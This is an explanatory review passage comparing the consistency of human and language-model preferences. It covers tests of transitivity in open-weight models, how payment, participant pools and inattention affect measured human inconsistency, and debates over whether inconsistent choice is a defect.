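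### Several rankings in one model

Mazeika and colleagues fitted one set of values to each model, a method that treats inconsistent answers as noise around a single ranking. Chawla and colleagues tested that assumption on seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model compared every pair among 50 items on four tasks: which joke is funnier, which pedestrian a self-driving car should sacrifice, which US city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. The pedestrian dilemmas came from the Moral Machine, an experiment that collected votes from the public.

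Chawla and colleagues tested for strong stochastic transitivity, a stricter condition than weak stochastic transitivity. If a model chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it must choose A over C at least 80% of the time to meet the condition. They measured how far the answers fell short of this, averaged over triples. To find out how large a shortfall chance alone would produce, they scored each item by its average share of wins. They then fitted a curve in which a bigger gap in score never makes the higher-scoring item less likely to win, and simulated 1,000 sets of answers from it.

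The real shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated ones for nearly every model and task. It also stayed significant within each of the eight combinations of wording and order, so pooling different prompts can't fully explain it. In one example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

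On the moral dilemmas, the typical excess shortfall ranged from 2.6 percentage points for GPT-OSS 20B to 9.2 for OLMo 3 7B. For Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, it was 0.02 points, which is statistically significant but too small to matter in practice.

Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ranking can explain the answers, however noisy the choices are. That conclusion holds only if the noise is the same for every option. Birnbaum's traveler has only one ranking but would fail their test, strong stochastic transitivity, which requires her to always choose Rome plus $1 over Paris. Mazeika and colleagues' model lets the noise differ from one outcome to another, so choices that follow it can fail the test too.

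As an alternative, Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of up to five rankings. In this model, the chooser draws one of the rankings for each comparison, then either flips a coin or makes a noisy Bradley–Terry choice based on that ranking. When fitted to four-fifths of the pairs, the mixture predicted the rest at least as well as a single ranking in most cases, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and half-lives.

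They summarize each mixture by its effective number of rankings. If ranking k has weight π(k), this is

exp(−sum of π(k) × ln π(k))

The effective number of rankings is 1 when one ranking has all the weight and 5 when five rankings share it equally. The public's votes on the moral dilemmas split into three rankings with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, so the effective number is about 2.6.

| Chooser | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
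|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Human votes, pooled | 2.57 | – | – | – |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

(An asterisk marks an estimate that Chawla and colleagues flag as unreliable because the fitting procedure converged poorly.)

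The human figure of 2.57 comes from the pooled votes of a crowd. The most common ranking in those votes protects children and pregnant women, while the second protects doctors and executives at their expense. The pooled votes would be the same whether each voter always followed one ranking, giving every individual a figure of 1, or everyone switched among all three. Because the pooled figure includes differences between people as well as any variation within them, 2.57 is more like a ceiling for the typical person than an estimate. Gemma 4 31B's answers, with a figure of 1.00, therefore varied less than the crowd's, but an ordinary person's answers might too.

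DeepSeek-R1 14B's figure of 4.89 may be unreliable, though it suggests more variety in one model than in a crowd. The mixture allowed only five rankings, so the estimate is close to the maximum. In Chawla and colleagues' tests on simulated data, the method was also less accurate when there were five rankings, when answers were very noisy, and when many rankings resembled one another.

Gemma 4 31B failed the test for a single ranking on the moral dilemmas, but its fitted mixture contained only one ranking. Bradley–Terry choices from one ranking always satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, even with coin flips added, so the mixture doesn't explain Gemma's violations.

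A model with several rankings doesn't necessarily have several sets of values, either. OLMo 3 7B had almost five rankings of cities by population, although there is only one correct order. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver, the 19th-largest city, third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, and similar confusion could explain some of the moral rankings. They also acknowledge that errors correlated across comparisons could look like several rankings, and that they have no independent evidence for the rankings they inferred.

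### What counts as one AI chooser

A human participant answers every question with the same memory and mostly the same tastes. For a language model, the nearest equivalent to a participant could be a single sample, a session, a persona or an average of many samples.

A single sample corresponds to one choice by a person, so it can't show inconsistency on its own. But an experimenter can take one sample for each of the three pairs in a triple and count the cycles, as she would with someone who answered each pair once. As Chawla and colleagues point out, a user receives one sampled response and never the average, so this method is also closest to what users see.

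A conversation is more like a participant, because the model can see the answers it has already given. If a model settled on a ranking at the start of each conversation, as the adviser does each day, no conversation would contain a cycle, and rankings would differ between conversations much as they do between people. Chawla and colleagues sampled each comparison separately, so their results can't show whether models behave like this.

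Treating each session with a model as a separate person also makes a study look larger than it is. If 400 sessions use the same prompts at a temperature of 0, they should all give the same answers, so they would amount to one chooser counted 400 times. At higher temperatures the answers vary, but the sessions still share one set of parameters. Adding sessions makes the estimate for that model more precise, just as asking one person more questions would, but it doesn't show how much models differ from one another.

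Differences between personas are more like differences between people. Mazeika and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B to answer as various American politicians. Its values as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with its values as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 with its values as Donald Trump. Pooling personas this different could create a majority cycle like the three friends'. Treating each persona as a separate chooser avoids this, but then the results describe the model's impression of a politician, which may be more consistent than the politician. To support a claim about the model as most people use it, an experimenter would have to test its default persona.

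An average of 20 samples is better compared with the majority choices of one person who answered each question 20 times, as Tversky's participants did, than with the choices of someone who answered once. In the two experiments that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reanalyzed, people's majority choices still formed 15% to 21% of the possible cycles, but the lotteries were probably much harder to compare than most of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes. The pooled rate of inconsistency is useful to a developer whose product takes a vote among 20 replies, but someone who acts on a single reply needs the rate for single answers.

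## How payment and the choice of participants change the rates

Most of the human rates reported so far come from students, and most of the lottery experiments paid participants for one of their choices, drawn at random. People who aren't students, or who expect no money, might be more or less consistent. This matters when comparing people with a language model, which never receives the winnings from the lotteries it chooses.

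### Paid and unpaid choices

Economists usually pay participants according to their choices, while psychologists often don't. Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, reviewed 74 studies that varied the payment. When people chose among gambles, traded or bargained, payment usually left average behavior about the same but often made it less varied. In one pricing experiment, higher stakes halved the spread of people's valuations without changing the average. Camerer and Hogarth suspect that payment mainly reduces the number of extreme answers from people who aren't trying.

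If payment makes everyone cautious, their answers will be more alike even if each person switches answers as often as before, so a smaller spread of answers doesn't prove that each person has become more consistent.

Better evidence comes from a guessing game in which people bet repeatedly on whether a red or a green light will come on. If red comes on 60% of the time, always betting on red wins most often, but people typically bet on it between 60% and 100% of the time. They bet on red more often when the stakes are higher. Someone who goes from betting on red 70% of the time to 90% cuts her switching rate from 42% to 18%. Camerer and Hogarth suggest that people vary their bets because the task is boring, and accept more boredom when they are paid more. If so, payment should also reduce some of the deliberate switching between lotteries. But half of Agranov and Ortoleva's Caltech students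 still varied their answers when the prizes went up to $45.

Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, measured risk-taking and consistency in the same people. Participants made ten choices between two gambles, listed in rows. Option A paid $2.00 or $1.60, and option B paid $3.85 or $0.10. For both options, the chance of the higher amount was 10% in the first row and rose by ten points per row to 100% in the last. Most people chose A in the first few rows and B in the rest. B improves relative to A with every row, so going back to A after choosing B is inconsistent unless the person is indifferent on several rows.

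Someone who cares only about the average payout chooses A four times. About 66% of people chose it more than four times when the stakes were low and real. When Holt and Laury multiplied the amounts by 20, the share was 56% if the money was hypothetical and 81% if it was real. Raising the amounts therefore made people much more cautious only when the money was real. In 2005 they reran the experiment because the order of the tasks could have influenced these results, and again found more caution with real stakes.

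The effect on consistency was much smaller. The table lists the tasks in the order people did them, although some people skipped the second or third.

| Task | Stakes | Real money | Went back to A after choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Yes | 13% |
| 2 | 20 to 90 times higher | No | 8% to 10% |
| 3 | 50 or 90 times higher | Yes | About 5.5% |
| 4 | Low | Yes | 6.6% |

People went back to A more often with hypothetical money than in either of the paid tasks that followed. But the rate also halved between the first and fourth tasks, which had identical stakes, so practice could explain the whole difference. The 5.5% rate is also only two of 37 people.

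Hackethal, Kirchler and colleagues (2020), in *On the (Ir)Relevance of Monetary Incentives in Risk Preference Elicitation Experiments*, avoided the problem of order by randomly assigning people to receive either a flat fee or a fee plus winnings. They tested 1,727 students, private investors and professional investors on four tasks, including Holt and Laury's list. Payment made students and professionals slightly more cautious on the list and had no detectable effect on average risk-taking anywhere else. It also had no detectable effect on how often people went back to A, how long they took to choose, or how closely their risk-taking matched across tasks.

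But with roughly 200 students in each group, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a change of three percentage points, about the gap between unpaid and paid choices in Holt and Laury's table. Payment probably has at most a small effect on consistency in tasks like these. Camerer and Hogarth also found no replicated study in which higher stakes alone had eliminated violations of rational choice.

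### Paying for one choice out of many

Paying people for one randomly drawn choice keeps an experiment affordable and prevents early winnings from affecting later choices. In theory, it also works as well as paying for every choice, because under expected utility theory the best answer to each question stays the best whatever the chance that the question counts.

Paying for only one randomly chosen decision makes each mistake cost very little. In the fifth row of Holt and Laury's list, B is worth 18 cents more than A on average. Because the row has only a one-in-ten chance of counting, choosing A costs an average of 1.8 cents. In an experiment with 200 choices, such as Spicer and colleagues' first, picking a lottery worth £1 less than the other costs an average of half a penny. Someone who finds careful thought tiring may reasonably decide that such small amounts aren't worth the effort.

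Holt and Laury think the random draw probably does weaken incentives, which is one reason they give for testing larger stakes. When the amounts are multiplied by 90, choosing A in the fifth row costs $1.62 even after allowing for the draw. People went back to A about as rarely at these stakes as in the final low-stakes task, so the low cost of mistakes doesn't seem to be the main cause of inconsistency on the list. Camerer and Hogarth thought paying for one choice in many was roughly the same as paying smaller amounts for all of them, at least when the choices are simple, but they wanted more careful tests.

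The list also makes it easy to be consistent, because people see all ten rows together and can correct a stray answer. If errors were equally likely in every row, an error rate of about 0.9% per choice would lead 7% of people to go back to A. At that error rate, people who faced the same choice twice would change their answer less than 2% of the time, far below the 10% to 31% in experiments that repeat choices between lotteries. These list results therefore can't serve as a benchmark for a model that answers one question at a time in fresh sessions.

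### Budget choices in a Dutch panel

*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) tested 1,182 adults to find out who chooses more consistently. They came from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each person divided points between two accounts 25 times. The exchange rate changed each time, so adding a point to one account might mean giving up two in the other. At the end, the computer picked one of the 25 rounds and paid out one of that round's two accounts, each with a 50% chance.

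Economists test choices like these for cycles by comparing what people chose with what else they could have afforded. Suppose a shopper spends $100 on basket A when basket B would have cost $90. The next week prices have changed, and she spends $100 on B when A would have cost $95. The first purchase implies that she prefers A to B, and the second implies the reverse.

The critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) measures how serious such conflicts are. It is the largest fraction to which all of a person's budgets can shrink without leaving a conflict. If the shopper had only $95 each week, B would still have cost less than her budget in the first week, but A would have used up her whole budget in the second. Her second purchase would then no longer show that she strictly prefers B, so her CCEI is 0.95. A score of 1 means that some consistent set of preferences fits every choice, so no shrinking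 is needed. Researchers have since calculated the index for GPT models.

The Dutch panel's average was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average. This doesn't mean 12% of choices were inconsistent. The index depends on the most costly conflicts, so a person with one bad conflict can score lower than a person with many mild ones.

Someone can score 1 and still choose badly. A person who puts every point in the first account gets a perfect score, even though she often buys the more expensive of two accounts that are equally likely to pay. About 2.5% of the panel did something close to this. To detect such choices, Choi and colleagues added a copy of each person's choices with the two accounts swapped, then recalculated the index. The average fell to 0.733.

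On a scale from 0 to 100, older people scored 5.1 points lower than younger people, and people with low incomes scored 3.3 points lower than those with high incomes. The gap between people with less and more education was 2.6 points, and women scored 2.4 points lower than men. Some of the age gap may come from participants having to choose a point on a graph with a mouse.

Among 517 households with similar income, education and family structure, a score one standard deviation higher for the person who handled the finances was also associated with about 18% more household wealth. The figure ranged from 15% to 19% across different versions of the analysis, and adjusting for past income, attitudes to risk and conscientiousness barely changed it. Choi and colleagues take this as evidence that the score reflects a general ability to make good decisions. That is plausible, but the estimate is imprecise,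 and the data can't show that consistency makes people richer.

The panel included 624 people who had also taken part in an earlier experiment by von Gaudecker and colleagues, which estimated how often each person chose between lotteries at random. The correlation between the two measures of consistency was only 0.178. Someone who is consistent on one test may therefore be inconsistent on another, and the same could be true of a language model.

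### Students, panels and online workers

In an earlier experiment with the same kind of task, 93 students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954 on consistency, even though they faced a stricter test, with 50 budgets instead of 25. Their average was 0.073 higher than the Dutch panel's, a larger difference than any between groups within the panel.

Students are also less noisy in other tasks. Snowberg and Yariv (2021), in *Testing the Waters*, gave the same paid survey to 819 of Caltech's 899 undergraduates, about 1,000 people representative of the US population, and about 1,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Both non-student groups gave noisier answers. The students were also less generous, closer to risk-neutral and better at reasoning tasks. Snowberg and Yariv suggest treating such student samples as an upper bound on how closely people follow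 the standard theory of rational choice.

The difference probably isn't due to the laboratory. When about 100 of the Caltech students took the survey in a laboratory with the researchers present, their answers were almost the same as the answers students gave online. Students who volunteered for experiments also differed little from those who didn't.

Online workers aren't a good substitute for the general public. In Snowberg and Yariv's study, only 7% of them were 55 or older, compared with 31% of the representative sample, and nearly twice as many had incomes below $20,000. Their answers predate today's chatbots, but an online worker could now have a language model answer the questions, and the measured human rate would then partly reflect the model's choices.

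The gap between groups was especially large on Hackethal and colleagues' version of Holt and Laury's list. About 7% of both students and professional investors went back to A after choosing B, compared with 23% of private investors. The professionals were no more consistent than the students, despite their experience with risk.

### What inattentive people do to a rate

Some of these gaps may come from a few people who answer at random. Suppose 10% of a sample do this and so switch on 50% of repeats, while everyone else switches on 20%. The switching rate for the whole sample is

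0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 20% = 23%

The effect is modest because the attentive people also switch fairly often. Inattentive people distort a rate much more when the inconsistency is otherwise rare, or when a single slip is enough to count a person as inconsistent. The table shows four invented samples in which 10% of people answer at random.

| Inconsistency | Attentive people | Random answers | Whole sample |
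|---|---|---|---|
| Switching, per repeat | 20% | 50% | 23% |
| Cycles, per triple | 10% | 25% | 11.5% |
| Choosing a dominated lottery, per choice | 1% | 50% | 5.9% |
| Going back to A on a ten-row list, per person | 7% | 99% | 16% |

The last row shows that random answers from a minority of private investors could produce the group's rate. Only 11 of the 1,024 ways of filling in the list avoid going back to A, so nearly everyone who answers at random will go back. If 17% of private investors had answered at random and the rest had been as consistent as the students, the group's rate would have been 23%. Some private investors may instead have misunderstood the task.

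Not all inattention makes people look inconsistent. Someone who always clicks the left-hand option never switches unless the options swap places.

If researchers try to remove inattentive participants by dropping everyone who chooses a dominated lottery, they also drop people who would make that mistake even when paying attention. The remaining sample then looks more consistent than people really are. A separate attention check, such as an instruction to select a particular answer, lets researchers exclude participants without using inconsistency as the criterion.

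### Ability and hunger

People with higher cognitive ability also tend to choose more consistently, though the link is weak. The Cognitive Reflection Test has three questions with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Among 467 members of the Dutch panel, the correlation between scores on this test and the CCEI was 0.193, so differences in one account for less than 4% of the variation in the other. Choi and colleagues cite a similar correlation, about 0.22, between IQ and consistency on lists of choices.

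In *Measurements of Rationality*, Sleboda and Sokolowska (2017) tested transitivity more directly. They asked 209 people online to choose between apartments, or between unnamed options, described by three features. People who did well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, or who said they enjoyed hard thinking, were more likely to choose transitively. People who judged each option as a whole were also more likely to choose transitively than those who compared the options feature by feature. A good part of the link between ability and transitivity may therefore come from the method people use to choose.

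More educated people also chose inconsistently less often. On Hackethal and colleagues' list, 13% of the private investors with a college degree went back to A. The overall rate was 23%, so the rate among the others must have been about a third. But greater ability doesn't reduce every kind of inconsistency, since Stanovich and West found that ability was unrelated to framing effects when each person saw only one version of a problem.

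Motivation can greatly affect how consistent choices are when the reward is food. In *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates*, Yamada (2017) had six marmoset monkeys choose between pairs of five foods, such as banana and white bread. Each monkey saw each pair twice when sated, twice when moderately fed and twice when hungry.

| State | Switching rate | Cycle rate |
|---|---|---|
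| Sated | 43% | 15.8% |
| Moderately fed | 43% | 15.4% |
| Hungry | 30% | 5.4% |

The monkeys' favorite foods stayed much the same, but hungry monkeys chose them more reliably. The drop in cycles was statistically significant (p = 0.039), while the drop in switching narrowly missed significance (p = 0.0502). With only six monkeys, the rates are very uncertain. Random error could explain all the cycles, since halving the switching rates gives 22% and 15%, which are higher than the monkeys' actual cycle rates.

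Hunger raises the value of food much as higher stakes raise the value of a lottery, yet payment seems to have affected people far less than hunger affected monkeys. One likely reason is that people who volunteer for an experiment already want to do well, whereas the sated monkeys, which ate neither food on 10% of trials, had little reason to care which one they got.

### Which human figure suits a model that isn't paid

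When a language model chooses between lotteries in a test, the money is hypothetical even if the prompt promises a payout. The closest human comparison is therefore with people who answered the same questions for a flat fee. But experimenters tie pay to choices partly to make people concentrate, and there is no reason to assume that a model without that incentive gets bored or careless the way a person does. Flat-fee participants who passed a separate attention check are therefore a better match than a sample that includes people clicking at random. If the only human data come from people whose pay depended on their choices, they are a reasonable substitute for comparing consistency, which payment changes little, but a poor one for comparing how much risk people take.

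The choice of participants can matter more than payment. Suppose a model fills in Holt and Laury's list many times and goes back to A in 10% of its attempts. It would look more consistent than the private investors, at 23%, and less consistent than the professionals and students, at 7%. Researchers would need a representative sample to claim that the model is more coherent than people in general, and a sample of financial advisers to claim that it could replace one.

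## Whether human inconsistency is a defect

People who call a language model less coherent than humans usually mean it as a criticism, and so assume that inconsistency is a fault. Psychologists, economists and biologists disagree about whether inconsistency is a fault even in humans. They also disagree about whether humans have settled preferences that their answers could conflict with.

### Constructed and discovered preferences

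In 1995 the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often have no stored preference to report, so they construct one when someone asks. *The Construction of Preference*, a 2006 book he edited with Sarah Lichtenstein, collects the evidence, including their work on preference reversals. Payne, Bettman and Johnson proposed that a person knows several ways of choosing, such as adding up the pros and cons of each option or crossing out every option that fails some minimum, and uses one that seems accurate enough for the effort it takes. A different task can prompt a different method, which may give a different answer.

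In a 2003 article, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec tested how arbitrary these constructed values can be. MBA students wrote down the last two digits of their social security numbers as a price in dollars. For each of six products, they said whether they would pay that price and then named the most they would pay. Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered an average of about $56 for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth about $16. The arbitrary number raised or lowered the prices but left their order mostly intact. Nearly all the students offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, and more for a fine wine than for an ordinary one.

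If that's right, someone whose values were partly set by a random number can still pass every test for cycles, so consistent choices are weak evidence of stable values. The size of the effect is in doubt, though, because Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis found much weaker effects in similar experiments in 2012.

Charles Plott, one of the two economists who had set out to discredit preference reversals, proposed in 1996 that people have stable preferences but need to discover them. In his account, people first answer unfamiliar questions impulsively, and practice, feedback and real stakes then bring their choices closer to what they want. If Plott is right, much of the inconsistency in experiments comes from inexperience. Slovic's view implies instead that people may have no underlying preference against which an answer could be wrong.

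Some evidence fits Plott's view. Dohmen and Gerasimou's participants became more consistent over five rounds, and Cox and Grether's reversed their preferences less often after a few auctions. But *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, 2016) also cites an experiment by Loomes, Starmer and Sugden in which reversals didn't become less common over six rounds with real money. And growing consistency doesn't prove that people are discovering their preferences, because someone who makes up an answer and then remembers it will also become more consistent. A better test would be whether people who start from different arbitrary numbers end up with the same valuations after practice.

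### Whether inconsistency costs people anything

The stamp collector with cyclic preferences approves of every swap she pays for but ends up with her original stamp and less money, so her preferences seem defective by her own standards.

Arkes and colleagues looked for people who had been repeatedly exploited because of cyclic choices. They found 107 articles on the subject, but none reported such a case. They also went through 1,036 articles on preference reversals and procedure invariance, and found only four that had tested whether reversals cost people money.

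In those four studies, experimenters traded against participants who reversed, and in three of them the participants learned to reverse less often. In an experiment by Cherry, Crocker and Shogren, the reversal rate started at 33%, halved after three rounds and fell below 5% after nine. In one group, Chu and Chu counted 55 reversals before trading began and one after three trades. In the exception, by Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien, participants reversed as often as before, but each reversal cost them 39% less.

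In 2011, one of the three also asked roughly 1,000 decision researchers for cases in which incoherence had made people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. They suggested ten studies. Only one warranted a closer look, and its bets were hypothetical. In an experiment with more than 800 people, those who broke the standard rules for choices over time and under risk earned more on average than those who followed them.

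These searches mainly show that few researchers have looked for harm from inconsistency. Arkes and colleagues say that a lack of evidence of harm isn't evidence that there is none. There is some evidence of harm elsewhere. In Tversky and Kahneman's pair of decisions, most people picked the worse combination even with no trader involved. In the Dutch panel, households whose financial decision-maker chose more consistently were wealthier, although that is only a correlation.

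The trading experiments also support the other side to some extent. People who stop reversing as soon as it costs them money don't seem to have been very attached to their original answers. Inconsistency did them little harm because they noticed the losses and changed their behavior. A language model that is tested against the same trader in a series of fresh sessions has no memory of the earlier losses to learn from.

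### When an inconsistent choice is a good one

Biologists have gone further and shown that an animal can sometimes do best by choosing in a cycle. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*, modeled a forager whose current options affect what it can expect later. Arkes and colleagues give a numerical example in which an animal can store up to 40 units of energy and starves if its reserves fall to zero. It burns one unit per period, and a successful search for food yields two. It can feed at three patches, but it chooses between only two at a time.

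| Patch | Chance of finding food | Average change in reserves per period | Chance of death from a predator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 | None |
| B | 55% | +0.1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| C | 75% | +0.5 | 1 in 100,000 |

When its reserves are between 15 and 38 units, the animal survives best by choosing B over A, C over B, and A over C. It chooses B over A because it only breaks even on average in A, so a run of bad luck could starve it. It chooses C over B because C offers more food at the same risk. It can choose A over C because both patches will still be there tomorrow. The animal can stay in A, where there are no predators, and move to C if its reserves run low, since C has enough food to rebuild them quickly. Patch B has too little food to do the same.

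The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* gives a human example from later work by the same group. A developer who renovates one house at a time might prefer house B to house A when only those two are for sale. But the houses take different amounts of time to renovate, so if house C is also for sale, buying A first could be the better plan.

The economist Amartya Sen gives an example of someone making seemingly inconsistent choices for a social reason. A guest at a dinner party declines the last apple in the basket out of politeness, but would have taken one if there had been two. Adding a second apple changes his choice between taking the first one and taking nothing, so his choices alone make him look inconsistent, even though he follows the same rule of good manners both times.

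A defender of consistency can reply that these choosers only seem inconsistent because their options were described in too little detail. Patch A with C nearby differs from patch A with B nearby, and taking an apple differs from taking the last apple. Described this way, the choices no longer conflict. The reply is fair, but anyone who makes it has to accept Sen's point that nobody can tell from the choices alone whether they are inconsistent. An observer also has to know what the chooser is trying to do.

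These examples excuse only a small part of the inconsistency in experiments. A participant choosing between lotteries won't starve after a bad draw, and she can't fall back later on the lotteries she turns down. Habits that serve people well elsewhere might explain their choices in the laboratory, but wouldn't make those choices good.

### Limited time and attention

People also have too little time to be fully consistent. Arkes and colleagues imagine someone who knows 150 people and holds 20 beliefs about each. Checking every pair of those 3,000 beliefs for conflicts would take 4,498,500 comparisons. They calculate that this would take more than six years of eight-hour days at one second per comparison, but the correct figure is about 156 such days. Their point still holds, since beliefs can also conflict in threes and fours, and there are vastly more of those combinations.

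This is a good reason not to expect perfect consistency from anyone, but it is a weaker excuse for a cycle among three lotteries, which involves only three choices. A chooser can also avoid conflicts without checking for them. Someone who always buys the cheapest option will never choose in a cycle while prices stay the same, however many options there are. But simple rules like this ignore most of what people care about.

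If careful thought is tiring, a shortcut that is right most of the time may be the best policy, even if it sometimes leads to conflicting choices. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates mistakes from improvable choices. A choice is improvable if someone with the same information and goals, but a perfect ability to work out the best option, would choose differently. A person who takes a sensible shortcut isn't making a mistake, but the resulting choice may still be improvable. The same shortcut would be harder to justify for a system that can compare options with little effort.

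### Welfare without consistent preferences

The economist Robert Sugden objects to the idea that people need consistent preferences to be well off. In a 2004 article and his 2018 book *The Community of Advantage*, he judges economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people to get what they want when they want it. A restaurant that offers both soup and salad serves a diner well if she orders soup today and salad tomorrow, whether or not she has a true preference between them.

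Sugden is also skeptical of economists who treat each person as a perfectly rational chooser trapped inside an error-prone one and try to work out what the inner chooser wants. If no such inner chooser exists, removing people's inconsistencies replaces their preferences with more consistent ones rather than revealing their true preferences.

This is a strong argument against overruling people for being inconsistent, but it is weaker when someone chooses on another person's behalf. If a financial adviser recommends one fund on Monday and another on Tuesday, and nothing about the client or the funds has changed, the adviser's freedom to want different things on different days does little to justify the new recommendation. Many of the choices people hand over to AI systems are likewise made on someone else's behalf.

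### What people do when they see their own inconsistencies

Another way to decide whether inconsistency is a defect is to ask the people who choose inconsistently. Nielsen and Rehbeck did this in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022) with 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. They tested six requirements, which economists call axioms. The first four are transitivity, making the same choice when a question is repeated, never choosing a dominated lottery, and sticking with a chosen option when other options are removed (a form of independence of irrelevant alternatives). The fifth, independence, requires someone who prefers A to B also to prefer a coin flip between A and C to a coin flip between B and C. The sixth, branch independence, requires her to keep that preference between the coin flips if D replaces C in both.

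Participants in the experiment first saw each requirement as a rule, drawn with colored circles, and decided whether to let the rule choose for them or to choose for themselves. For example, someone who accepted the transitivity rule and then chose A over B and B over C would automatically get A over C. Next, they chose between lotteries that Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked because such lotteries tend to provoke violations. Finally, they saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and their own choices, and could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. Any of these decisions could determine their payment.

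Nielsen and Rehbeck also included the reverse of each rule, such as "if you choose A over B and B over C, we choose C over A," to test whether people would accept any rule an experimenter offered.

| Rule | Accepted the rule | Violations by people who accepted it | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 83% | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
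| Same choice from a smaller menu | 83% | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Same choice on a repeat | 85% | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| No dominated lotteries | 90% | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Independence | 83% | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Branch independence | 82% | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| All six | About 85% | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| The six reversed rules | 11% | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

(The last three columns are shares of violations. The remainder are cases in which people did both or changed their choices without removing the conflict.)

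Most people wanted to follow the rules, but those who had accepted a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't, a difference that chance could explain. When people saw their violations, they changed their choices in 47% of cases and gave up the rule in only 13%. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by the participants' own standards. 85% of their participants wanted a computer to repeat their choices for them, which is surprising because most of the switchers Agranov and Ortoleva questioned said they had switched on purpose.

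Over a third of the conflicts remained, and fatigue may explain some of them. People left 31% of conflicts alone at their first opportunity to revise and 40% at their last. In another version, people were charged $1 to choose without the rule. This led to more conflicts, and the share left alone rose from 33% at the first opportunity to 65% at the last.

The table also suggests that people can't correct an error they don't understand. The rule against dominated lotteries was the most popular of the six, yet people fixed only 29% of their violations of it. They surely didn't want less money, so they probably couldn't see that one lottery was worse than the other, even after reading an explanation. If so, the revision rate partly measures how easy an inconsistency is to recognize.

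### How well the result holds up

*Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalyzed the data one rule at a time to test whether people changed their choices more often to fit a real rule than to fit its reverse. After accounting for each person having given several answers, the difference was statistically significant only for transitivity and for the rule about smaller menus.

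Bayle and colleagues say they found no evidence that people regard violations of the other four as mistakes. For repeated choices, however, this is weak evidence. People corrected 79% of their 52 violations, but hardly anyone had accepted the reversed rule, so there were only seven violations of it for comparison. Bayle and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call for a larger sample.

They then ran a new experiment on the smaller-menu rule with 451 people online. People again corrected more violations of the real rule than of the reversed one, but the rates were only 21% and 7%. In the original laboratory experiment, the rate for the real rule, calculated the same way, was 71%. Many of the online participants also seem to have been confused. Of them, 78% accepted the real rule and 51% accepted the reversed rule, so at least 29% accepted two rules that contradict each other.

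The case for calling inconsistency a defect is weakest for independence. In 1974 Slovic and Tversky found that many people kept violating it after reading an argument in its favor, and Humphrey and Kruse have recently found the same. In an online experiment with 500 people, Nielsen and Rehbeck compared participants by their scores on a test of cognitive reflection. When their lottery choices conflicted with independence, below-average scorers changed the choices in 36% of cases and dropped the rule in 17%. Above-average scorers changed their choices in 27% and dropped the rule in 30%. If violating independence were simply a mistake, the more reflective people should have been more willing to correct it.

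Revision has had a similar effect on choices that don't involve abstract rules. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) showed Cornell students the conflicts among their own hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. After the 596 students who took part had reconsidered, their choices were, on average, more consistent with almost all the axioms.

All these experiments put some pressure on people to be consistent. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) observes that both main ways of testing whether violations are mistakes involve some "education" or "preaching." Pointing out a conflict suggests that something needs fixing. The reversed rules are a partial safeguard, because people who only wanted to please the experimenter would have changed their choices to fit those rules too.

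### Detecting choices that could be improved

There might be a better way than people's revisions to tell which of their choices could be improved. Bernheim, Nielsen and colleagues compared three methods in experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. One checks whether people understood the options, and another asks how confident they are in their choices. The third gives them similar tasks without risk, in which one answer is objectively best, and looks for the same pattern of choices. For example, a lottery might pay the contents of one of 100 boxes of money, drawn at random, while the riskless version pays the average of all 100. Anyone who values the riskless version below that average is making an error, so if they undervalue the lottery in a similar way, that might be an error too.

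They applied the methods to two well-known patterns, people's reluctance to take small gambles that favor them and the common ratio effect, which violates independence. In the common ratio effect, many people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, although the second pair is the first with both chances divided by four.

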